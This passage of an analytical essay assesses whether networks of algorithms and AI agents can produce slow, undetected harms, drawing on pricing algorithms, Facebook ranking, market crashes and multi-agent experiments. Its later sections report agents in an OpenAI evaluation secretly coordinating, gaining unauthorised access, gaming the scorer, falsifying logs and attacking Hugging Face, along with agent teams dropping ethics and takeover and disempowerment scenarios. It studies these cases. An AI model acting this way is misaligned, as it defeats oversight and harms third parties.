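It is unclear whether anyone intended the high margins at the German petrol stations. According to Clark and Ershov, the software's developers say that most customers let it set prices without human intervention, which makes it less likely that station managers were aiming for a jointly high price. But a supplier shared by competing stations could still have coordinated their prices.

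Germany also had part of the monitoring it needed, since a public office was collecting every price. Yet in 2018 the Monopoly Commission, which advises the government, said it needed more monitoring and evidence before deciding whether pricing algorithms called for changes in the law.

Facebook's 2018 ranking change only partly meets the steering criterion. If angry posts had stopped attracting comments, the ranking would have promoted something else, so it was steering towards comments rather than anger. But while anger did attract comments, another angry page could have taken the place of any that was removed. Learning also explains only part of the change, because people decided how many points a comment was worth and the model learned only which posts would draw comments.

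Facebook's later ranking fault does not count as slow, because its effect appeared as a surge. Monitoring detected the surge but failed to identify its cause.

GPT-4o's training would probably have brought flattery back after a disturbance, since it kept rewarding answers that users liked. The released model did not bring it back when OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, on the Sunday night after the release. That change removed much of the problem before OpenAI restored the older version. The update is also only a partial example of an outcome that nobody had as a goal. No single training change called for flattery, but the resulting tendency was inside one model, where a direct test would have found it.

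### The case for precedent

Supporters of the argument can point to very different systems that share a structure. Each part does a local job, the harm appears in a measure of the whole system, and the checks apply mainly to the parts. At Knight Capital, one part of the system detected that customers' orders were complete, but according to the SEC this information never reached the program that was still sending orders to the exchanges. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to a model separately before combining them.

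The components were also far simpler than today's AI systems. The selling program in the flash crash followed a single rule, and the sellers in the early pricing simulations only updated a table of scores. If programs this simple can jointly produce an outcome that none was designed for, such outcomes do not require sophisticated components. Agents built on language models can also read and adapt to one another's output, which gives them more ways to influence each other.

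This reasoning better supports the claim that a bad joint outcome is possible than the claim that it is likely, because more capable components may be better at avoiding such outcomes as well as producing them. For instance, a selling program that took the price into account would have slowed its selling when the market fell. The Nasdaq case doesn't fit the reasoning, because its components were experienced human traders.

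Simple components are also easier to inspect. Clark and Ershov point out that a program's pricing rules are in its code, whereas people who collude keep theirs in their heads. They suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before use and flag any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. Nobody can read a language model's pricing rule from its code, although authorities could still test the model in a simulated market. Modern systems may therefore be harder to monitor than these precedents, which helps the supporters' conclusion but weakens their analogy.

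### The case against, with replies

Critics can object that in most of these cases a company chose the objective and profited from the result. Facebook decided how many points a comment earned, petrol stations bought software that promised higher profits, and Nasdaq dealers earned more from a wider gap between buying and selling prices. On this view, ordinary commercial incentives explain the cases without any need to invoke networks that optimise.

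However, a company that chooses an objective does not choose all its consequences. Facebook wanted more comments, but some of its staff considered the angrier posts a drawback. OpenAI withdrew its update within days. The objection still explains why several of the effects lasted, because a company has little reason to look for a problem that earns it money and even less reason to fix it. A shift in users' political opinions might earn a social media company nothing, so we cannot infer from these cases how long such a shift would last.

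A second objection is that insiders knew about some of these effects and tolerated them. It applies most clearly to Nasdaq. After newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's study, the NASD publicly denied the problem and sponsored economic research to discredit the finding. One of its research contracts with an outside economist let it block publication for $1,000.

Supporters can fall back on the weaker version of premise 4, in which some people know about the shift but cannot act on it. Facebook's case partly fits this version, because the researchers who saw the problem could not change the ranking alone. Nasdaq does not fit even this version, because the NASD's senior managers received the memo and had both the power and the duty to act. A better statistical test would have added little. The NASD's remedies therefore included giving people from outside the industry a majority on its board,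 as well as committing $100 million to surveillance and staff.

The speed of the two crashes is harder for supporters to account for. They might say that a crash is a fast version of the same process, and that smaller steps would have escaped the automatic safeguards. The futures exchange's safeguard acted when there was a danger of the price moving more than six index points, at a time when the index was a little above 1,000. A fall of a tenth of a point an hour would never have triggered it.

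But the flash crash probably depended on speed. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that all the short-term traders together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while the large seller wanted to sell 75,000. Prices collapsed because too few longer-term buyers arrived within a few minutes to absorb the sale. If the seller had spread it over a week, those buyers would have had time to arrive. The crash is therefore evidence that normal behaviour by each trader can combine into a disaster, but not a small-scale model of slow drift. The fault behind Knight's losses would also have mattered little at a few trades a day.

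Critics can also say that collusion serves each seller's goal of profit, so a high price is hardly an alien outcome for a group of sellers. The reply is that the group maintains restraint, which no seller wants for its own sake.

This reply is correct, but collusion is unusually easy to monitor. Anyone who knows that sellers want profit knows to watch prices and margins, whereas the moderation bots' operator has no such clue. Supporters can use this to strengthen their argument, because in Germany about three years passed before researchers reported an effect on even the most obvious variable in the market, using data the authorities already collected. An effect on a less obvious variable might take longer to find. But part of the delay came from the time academic research takes, which a regulator with its own analysts could shorten.

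### The selection problem

All seven cases are known only because somebody detected them. If people eventually detect a fraction *p* of all such cases, then for every case they detect, there are on average (1 − *p*)/*p* that they never detect. Seven known cases would therefore imply about one undetected case if *p* is 0.9, and about 693 if *p* is 0.01. The seven cases are equally compatible with both figures, so they show that detection is sometimes late, but not how often it never happens.

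The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Huge losses or price falls made the two crashes obvious. Outsiders found the patterns at Nasdaq and the German petrol stations because they could obtain the prices. Internal documents exposed Facebook's two problems, and OpenAI's users could see the flattery themselves. People would be much less likely to discover a slow change inside a private system if nothing leaked and no one was obviously harmed.

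Selection also favours cases with short delays. If a problem began in 2017 and takes 20 years to surface, nobody can include it in a list of cases before 2037. The average delay among known cases therefore probably underestimates the average for all cases.

Supporters might point out that nobody would have found a slow effect that defeated every monitor. The lack of a complete precedent is therefore only weak evidence against the argument. But it doesn't support the argument either, because the list of known cases would look the same if no such effect had ever occurred.

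### A search that could estimate the rate

To estimate how many cases go undetected, researchers would have to choose where to look before knowing what they would find. They could take a random sample of markets or online services, specify the aggregate variable and the size of shift that matters, and test each one against a fixed baseline. They would then count how many of the shifts they found were already known to someone who could act on them.

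The German price records come closest to making this possible, because they cover every petrol station in the country, including those nobody suspected. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities also take a census of pricing software. This would show which stations had adopted it, which otherwise has to be guessed, and whether competitors used the same program.

The count would need correcting for the test's own errors. Suppose a test flags 5 per cent of markets where nothing has happened and 80 per cent of those with a real shift. If *t* is the true proportion with a shift, the proportion flagged is

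0.8*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*).

If the researchers tested 300 markets and flagged 30, or 10 per cent, *t* would be about 6.7 per cent, or 20 markets. If officials or companies already knew about four of those, the detection rate would be roughly one in five. Sampling error alone means the true number of affected markets could be anywhere from about 6 to 34, so a useful estimate would need a larger sample. If the researchers flagged only 12 of the 300, false alarms could account for all of them. They could measure the 80 per cent figure by adding artificial shifts of known size to old records and counting how many the test detected.

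The researchers' choice of comparison for each market also matters. The SEC found a particularly good one for Nasdaq in Instinet, a private trading system that did not show its quotes to the general public. Dealers regularly quoted odd eighths on Instinet for the same shares that they quoted only in even eighths on Nasdaq. About 85 per cent of their quotes on Instinet were better than the best prices on Nasdaq. Because the same dealers were trading the same shares, differences between companies or dealers could not explain the pattern. Few systems offer such a natural comparison, so researchers may have to create one by experiment.

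Two independent searches of the same population would give another estimate. Suppose one team analyses prices and finds 20 cases, a second team reviews internal documents and finds 15, and five cases appear on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's cases. If it has also found a quarter of all cases, there are 15 × 4 = 60 in total. The two teams have found 30 of them, so 30 remain undetected.

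Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from animals that they catch, mark and release. It assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. But both teams would tend to find the most blatant cases, which would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. Neither kind of search could detect shifts in a variable that no researcher thought to measure.

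### How far the cases support each premise

The cases support premise 3 best. Knight had a monitoring screen and OpenAI ran tests before release, but both checks missed or obscured a serious problem because they measured the wrong things or did not connect what they measured. The flash crash and Facebook's 2018 ranking change also strongly support the weak reading of premise 1, that components can produce a joint outcome that none of them aims at.

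There is moderate support for the strong reading, in which the network restores an outcome after a disturbance. The clearest demonstrations come from simulated sellers, and evidence from German petrol stations suggests something similar happened in a real market. The outcome on Nasdaq also resisted disturbance, but people consciously enforced it.

Premise 2 has moderate to weak support. Margins at the German stations took about a year to rise, and the change in political posts on Facebook took months. Neither case shows that the individual steps were too small for a well-designed test to detect, and the German effect was large enough for researchers to find once they looked.

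The cases point towards a different claim from premise 4. At Nasdaq and Facebook, people inside the organisation had noticed the problem, and it continued because those with the power to stop it did not. Only the German case lends much support to the idea that nobody had measured the effect, and even there the data was public.

Premise 5 has the weakest support from these seven cases. OpenAI reversed its update in days. Several Nasdaq dealers also changed their quotes within days of the first newspaper reports, although the reports may not have been the only cause. An NASD executive had urged dealers at a meeting on 24 May 1994, two days before the reports appeared, to narrow their prices. The experiment on X is better evidence that a shift can outlast its cause, because opinions did not return to where they had been after researchers switched the algorithm off.

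## What groups of AI agents have been observed to do

Most of the cases from markets and social networks involved programs much simpler than current AI agents. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. But by May 2026, researchers had seen groups of language-model agents do several things nobody had asked them to do. Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack another company.

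### Agreement without instructions

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language-model agents would settle on a shared convention without being asked to. In the main version, 24 agents ran on the same model. A program repeatedly picked two at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds. It did not know that it belonged to a group, and it earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

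With each of four models, the whole group ended up using a single letter. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The letters are arbitrary, so each should win about equally often, but some won far more often than others. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler version with two letters, Q and M. When they asked Llama 3.1 agents with no history to choose 10,000 times, the agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance. After two rounds of play, the figure rose to 56.3 per cent, a difference chance could not easily explain.

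The difference came from how the agents reacted to their history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history would have chosen Q just as often if the model treated the letters alike, but it did so only 45 per cent of the time. Agents then kept meeting others who favoured M, so the preference grew until the group agreed.

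The agents were therefore unbiased only before they had any history. An auditor could have found the bias without running a group, by giving a single agent invented histories. About 570 choices by agents with a history of two typical rounds would be enough to detect the bias at three standard errors, whereas 10,000 choices by new agents showed none.

The preference also survived another test, in which the researchers gave every agent a record of successful rounds on the weaker letter. Llama 3.1 groups still moved to the stronger letter, M, without outside pressure. This fits Flint's definition of an optimising system, since the group reaches the same state from different starting points, and no agent has M as a goal. It fails the causal test for the same reason a market does. The agents respond to points, so they would keep choosing M even if its success came to have quite different effects.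 It is still a clearer example of premise 1 than the language models that kept prices high, because those sellers had profit as a goal.

Agents can also reach agreement when they gain nothing from it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) split groups of agents evenly between two meaningless options. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory and were not told to follow the majority, but most models tended to follow it.

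The researchers described this tendency with one formula. If *m* is the share of agents supporting an option minus the share supporting the other, the probability that the next agent chooses the first option is

P = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and *β* is the "majority force", which measures how strongly agents are pulled towards the more popular option. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support option A, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 3, the next agent chooses A with 77 per cent probability. That is higher than A's current share, so A's lead tends to grow. If *β* is 1, the probability is just under 60 per cent and the lead stops growing. If *β* is lower still, the group drifts back towards an even split.

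Larger groups need a stronger pull towards the majority to agree completely. If *β* is the strength of that pull, each agent still chooses the unpopular option with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*), even when nearly everyone agrees. A group of *N* agents therefore averages fewer than one dissenter only if *β* is above about (ln *N*)/2. De Marzo and colleagues derive this threshold, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

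In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. The estimated group size limit for reaching agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents' tendency to follow the majority was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size in the study. The evidence at that size is thin, because the researchers timed only one GPT-4 Turbo group of 1,000.

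Conformity like this would undo the cancelling out that normally limits the combined effect of independent bots. If 1,000 bots each picked a side at random, one side would typically lead by about 32, such as 516 to 484. With a majority force of 3.75, which reproduces GPT-4 Turbo's results, the next bot would choose the leading side 56 per cent of the time. The lead would grow, and nearly all the bots would agree after each had chosen only a few times. If somebody then switched 200 of them to the other side, each bot asked afterwards would, by the same formula, still choose the majority side about 99 per cent of the time.

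Such a group restores agreement, though chance decides which option it agrees on. De Marzo and colleagues ensured this by swapping the options' names at random, because most models preferred some names to others, with an especially strong preference for "yes" over "no". Real options usually have meaningful names, so a real group might combine conformity with a bias towards a particular answer, as the groups choosing letters did.

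*Science Advances* has since published the study. De Marzo told Öz (2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*) that the study shows a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The agents never had to divide up work or resist a mistaken majority. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and in both an observer who counted the agents' choices would have seen the agreement form.

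### When success conflicts with good behaviour

Companies want agents to produce sales, clicks and finished projects, and dishonesty is sometimes the quickest way to get them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when a model learns from an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people, who each chose between two messages. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second method, which produced the figures below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

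Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content before and after training. The table gives the percentage of messages that it flagged.

| Type of harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
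| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

In the study's most striking result, Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189 per cent, though more than 95 per cent of posts were still not flagged. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, but the other eight figures rose even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so at least some of what the model learned also worked on people.

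Deception spread here without anyone asking for it, because it correlated with winning, which is the shared-proxy mechanism described earlier. But the change occurred within a single model, where a direct test can find it. Someone who knew Qwen's earlier rate of disinformation would need to check only about 150 new posts for the increase to reach three standard errors. The change in Llama's sales pitches was much harder to detect and would take nearly 20,000 pitches to reach the same threshold.

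This experiment comes closest to premise 2, although El and Zou trained each model only once. If every retraining raised misrepresentation by 14 per cent, as Llama's did, ten rounds would raise it from 2.3 to about 8.5 per cent of pitches. A company that compared each version only with the one before might never notice. But nobody has shown that the increases would repeat, and the fall in Llama's disinformation is a reason to doubt that they would.

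A team of agents can also behave worse than a single agent running on the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared the two on 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem that had led a real company into trouble with a US regulator, such as how a regional bank could increase its profits. In the other two, a software team built one program to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views, and another to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

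With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents scored higher than single agents on the business goal but lower on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The consultancy teams' proposals scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than those of single agents, on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

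The records suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Second, agents who did raise concerns often got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped e-mailing them. In one software run, an agent wrote a fairly balanced way to rank news but then approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

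An auditor who read only the financial projections would probably have found nothing wrong, which supports premise 3. But the finished proposal contained the problem in plain words. The business goal was in the client's request from the start, much as Riedl's agents already knew they had to reach the hidden number. The emergent change was the loss of a constraint, and nothing in the study suggests that the teams acquired a goal of their own.

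The gap depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. For OpenAI's models, it appeared in only some scenarios. Better training of individual agents can therefore fix some group failures, but testing an agent alone does not show which ones the training has fixed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

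On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit known flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but some that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

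More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. Many aimed to trick the automatic scorer into passing them on impossible tasks. On 11 July, hundreds of them began targeting Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

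Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, according to a presentation that OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI told METR that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June. In August, Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had cleared the original message board without detecting it, and that agents later set up another. Each of these earlier events could have looked like a local technical problem, but together they showed agents communicating and gaining access that their tasks did not require.

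OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some monitoring systems for the evaluations that led to the attack, as Anderson notes.

The investigation gives good evidence that goals can spread between agents. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Of the 533 agents using the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their "peers". One agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. As in the normalisation of deviance, the agents judged what was acceptable by what others had already done.

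However, these agents were not a random sample. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so those that did may have needed little persuasion. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6 per cent of them used the board. The 90 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would have responded to the same messages.

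The group also had leaders. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and others passed its instructions on. Of 30 agents METR examined at random, nine had received work that originated with this one. Many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main attack coordinators METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. This may mean the group depended on its coordinators, but the evidence is unclear because many ordinary members stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little of use. The group's return after OpenAI cleared the first board is better evidence that it could recover from a disturbance.

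The agents discussed the group's aim openly in their messages and reasoning, so an investigator did not have to infer it from statistics. They exchanged about 14,000 messages and files a day, so an investigator could have seen that something was wrong just by counting messages between supposedly isolated agents.

Understanding the details was much harder because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse most of them. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although every example the investigators found was a small test. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. This still matters for audits, because a log is weaker evidence if the agent it describes can change it.

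The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public websites to coordinate across separate test runs. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude agents for a spying campaign in which the individual tasks looked harmless. The campaign shows that checks on single agents can miss the harm their tasks cause in combination, but the hackers had planned the campaign, so an investigator could trace it to them.

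### Comparison with the five premises

None of these cases meets all five premises. The table compares the four experiments and the Hugging Face attack on the points where they differ most.

| Case | Was the outcome nobody's goal? | Did it build up slowly? | Would tests of single agents miss it? | Was it hard to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared letter | Yes | No | Yes, for agents with no history | For some models |
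| A majority choice | Yes | No | Partly | In theory |
| Deceptive messages to an audience | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Unethical advice from business teams | Yes | No | Yes | Less so with a newer model |
| The attack on Hugging Face | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The experiments give premise 1 much better support than it had in February 2025, especially on the weak reading. The groups choosing letters also support the strong reading, since they returned to an outcome that no agent wanted for its own sake. These groups are still not an example of collective agency if that means a group with its own goal under the causal test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a better candidate, because they changed their methods when one failed and gave up their own interests for a common aim. But many of them explicitly held that aim, so the attack does not fit premise 1.

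Premise 2 has almost no direct support from studies of language-model agents. The groups in the first two experiments agreed after a limited number of choices, and the attack took days. None of the studies compared a working network of agents with a fixed baseline over months, so they could not have found a slow shift.

The evidence on premises 3 and 4 differs between the laboratory and the outside world. In the experiments, the researchers chose the aggregate variable beforehand and measured it from the start. At OpenAI, apparently nobody was counting messages between agents, though a company could easily have done so. That count is far less obscure than a small shift in users' political opinions. The attack does lend some support to premise 5, because agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

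Drift could build up across many runs of an agent, even if each lasts only days, because shared records and training data can outlast the agents that produced them. Anderson expects accounts of the Hugging Face incident to enter the training data of future models. If similar incidents recur, he argues, each generation of models could become slightly more inclined to form such groups. He does not expect a large effect, and no experiment has yet measured the effect.

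## Whether slowness helps the monitors or defeats them

Premise 5 says that a shift is hard to correct by the time its effect is plain. The natural objection is that a slow process gives investigators more data and more time to act than a sudden one. If models did become slightly more inclined to form rogue groups with each generation, as Anderson suggests, developers would have years to find out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an online critique, makes the same objection to the idea that people could gradually lose their influence to AI. It argues that by the time an AI takeover or a coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, but that people can study a gradual problem as it unfolds and could use powerful AI to help solve it. It concludes that much of the work can wait.

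Defenders of premise 5 can reply that slow effects compound, that people forget what was normal, and that society comes to depend on whatever is causing the change.

### Small changes that compound

A quantity that grows by 0.5 per cent a month is only 6 per cent larger after a year but about 82 per cent larger after ten years (1.005¹²⁰ ≈ 1.82). If it grew every month by the same amount as in the first month, it would be 60 per cent larger after ten years. After 20 years, the increase is 231 per cent with compounding and 120 per cent without.

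Growth compounds only if each step is proportional to the level already reached. The weekly reallocation of traffic to higher-scoring bots compounds roughly this way while there are still few tilted bots. A constant push of a hundredth of a point a day produces linear growth instead.

How hard a compounding change is to detect depends more on the kind of random variation around it than on the compounding, which does not hide a change by itself. Suppose that monthly readings vary randomly by about 2 per cent, and that one month's variation does not carry over to the next. A test for a trend would then typically reach three standard errors after a year. If the random movements accumulated instead, as they do in share prices, the test would typically take 12 years to reach that level. The table repeats the calculation for faster and slower growth.

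| Growth per month | Time to detect if variation fades | Total growth by then | Time to detect if variation accumulates | Total growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 months | 10% | 9 months | 20% |
| 0.5% | 12 months | 6% | 12 years | 105% |
| 0.25% | 19 months | 5% | 48 years | 321% |

For growth *d* and variation *σ*, the detection times are roughly (3*σ*√12/*d*)^(2/3) months if variation fades and (3*σ*/*d*)² months if it accumulates. Halving the speed therefore multiplies the detection time by 1.6 if variation fades and by 4 if it accumulates. Since the process also moves half as fast, by the time it is detected it has done about a fifth less if variation fades, but twice as much if it accumulates. The natural objection therefore holds only for variables whose variation fades.

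### Forgetting what was normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a human version of the moving baseline, which he called the *shifting baseline syndrome*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. Stocks had fallen further by the time the next generation began work, and the lower level became the new standard. If a stock falls by 2 per cent a year, someone with a 30-year career sees it shrink by 45 per cent. Three such careers in succession cover a loss of 84 per cent, which none of the three people sees in full.

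Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones did. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common there, although older people in the same communities could remember it.

This baseline, unlike the rolling average in an anomaly detector, moves because people retire. The newcomers never see a deviation, so nobody has to grow tolerant of one the way NASA's engineers did.

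Old records can restore the original standard, even if they were made for another purpose. In 2009 Loren McClenachan used photographs of tourists with their catches in Key West, Florida, to estimate that the average trophy fish had shrunk from about 20 kilograms in the 1950s to 2.3 kilograms in 2007. Pauly's effect is therefore a bigger problem for things that leave no record, such as how often people used to check a decision before software made it for them. The effect may also set in faster in AI than in fishing, since companies replace models within months and a new engineer may never have used those from three years earlier.

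### Why correction costs more each year

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, the technology has become so embedded that changing it is expensive and slow.

The operator could easily switch off the moderation bots in their first month. Ten years later, it may have dismissed its human moderators, and advertisers and political parties may have organised their work around the feed. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, adds that people may lose skills they no longer practise, including critical thinking and decision-making. If so, the human alternative gets worse while the operator decides whether to return to it.

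Dependence can also create opponents of change. On the podcast AXRP (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". They would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them from trying. Similarly, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects workers and companies whose income depends on AI to form a bloc to defend it.

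Entrenched choices can sometimes still be corrected. Railway gauge is a standard example of *lock-in*, in which sunk costs and the need to match everyone else hold a choice in place. But in 1886 railways across the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track over about two days, to bring their gauge into line with the North's. They could do this because they agreed on the problem and the date, and had prepared for months.

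*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Evidence that people have little influence at one moment establishes only the first condition. Premise 5 doesn't require permanence, but supporting it still takes evidence of how hard the shift would be to reverse, as well as how large it is. That difficulty depends partly on people's choices. Collingridge recommended preferring technologies that are easy to correct, and an operator could follow this advice by keeping enough human moderators to run the site without the bots.

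### Three accounts of slow catastrophe

The first of two scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is slow. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, and poorly for those they cannot, such as helping the voter work out what is true. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so society gets more and more of what it can measure. A police force judged by complaints and by how safe people say they feel ends up suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security.

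For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the repairs become too complicated for people to reason through and also depend on trial and error. In the end, millions of systems pursuing simple goals collectively work against any large attempt at reform.

In this scenario, many people sense that something is wrong and support reform, but the reforms are poorly aimed. Experts disagree because people really are getting richer for a time, and countries that slow down fall behind. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Comparison with a fixed baseline can also mislead, because a 20-year record of complaints would show steady improvement if the police were suppressing them. Christiano has since acknowledged that this slow stage might look brief to an onlooker.

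*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one. In the decisive kind, a single misaligned superintelligence quickly disrupts almost every system that society relies on. In the accumulative kind, many AI systems each do limited damage to particular parts of the economy, politics or the military. Damage in one part worsens the damage in others, and society gradually becomes less able to recover. Eventually a shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

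In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-made falsehoods have ruined public debate and surveillance is widespread. A sudden collapse follows when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, and markets, public order and international peace fail in turn. Everyone in 2040 would have noticed the separate harms, but they could have missed the loss of resilience because different bodies assess different risks and may not combine their findings.

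Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has an incentive to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that incentive weakens, as do similar incentives in the economy and in culture. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each change makes the others worse, since people with less economic power also have less influence over the state.

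The process could begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Important work will shift towards those teams if they are more efficient, even if their output reflects human values less well.

| Account | What changes slowly | Does it have to go undetected? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation bots | Average political opinion | Yes |
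| Christiano's first scenario | How well measures reflect what people want | Partly, because people sense a problem but cannot agree on it |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis | Society's ability to recover from shocks | Only the combined effect |
| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | How much institutions need people | No |

Better monitoring would therefore help most with the moderation bots and least with gradual disempowerment. Even if everybody could watch wages fall as a share of national income each quarter, each company and country might still lose by being the first to stop. Detection still matters here, because the loss of control may be harder to see in some institutions than in the economy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect subtle losses of human control until they have given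 up their authority, and suggests long-term studies that could reveal the trend earlier.

### Whether people would respond in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone would lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted. People would stop earning wages, but owners of capital would still receive income from it, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. A small group of people would probably become extremely powerful. The paper's guess is that all humans losing power to technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

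It also argues that the process requires AI systems to be only partly aligned, and that this state is unstable. While society was slowly losing control, millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would probably make progress and correct the problem. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

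The critique contains a good reply to its own argument. It describes a scenario in which about 20 leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Truthful assistants are still sold, but most people dismiss their warnings as attacks on their way of life. The sycophantic ChatGPT update gives this scenario some support, since users in a trial liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it once the flattery became obvious.

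The point about concentrated power is convincing but only partly reassuring. If a small group were in control, outsiders would know whom to investigate. However, that group would also benefit from the shift and have the power to prevent its correction, much like the Nasdaq dealers but on a larger scale.

Jedlička objects on sociological grounds that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes risks worse but leave out feedback that would restrain them, and that both treat the public as largely passive. Yet the Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters more recently went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will spread fairly uniformly around the world, although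 the United States, the European Union and China already regulate it differently.

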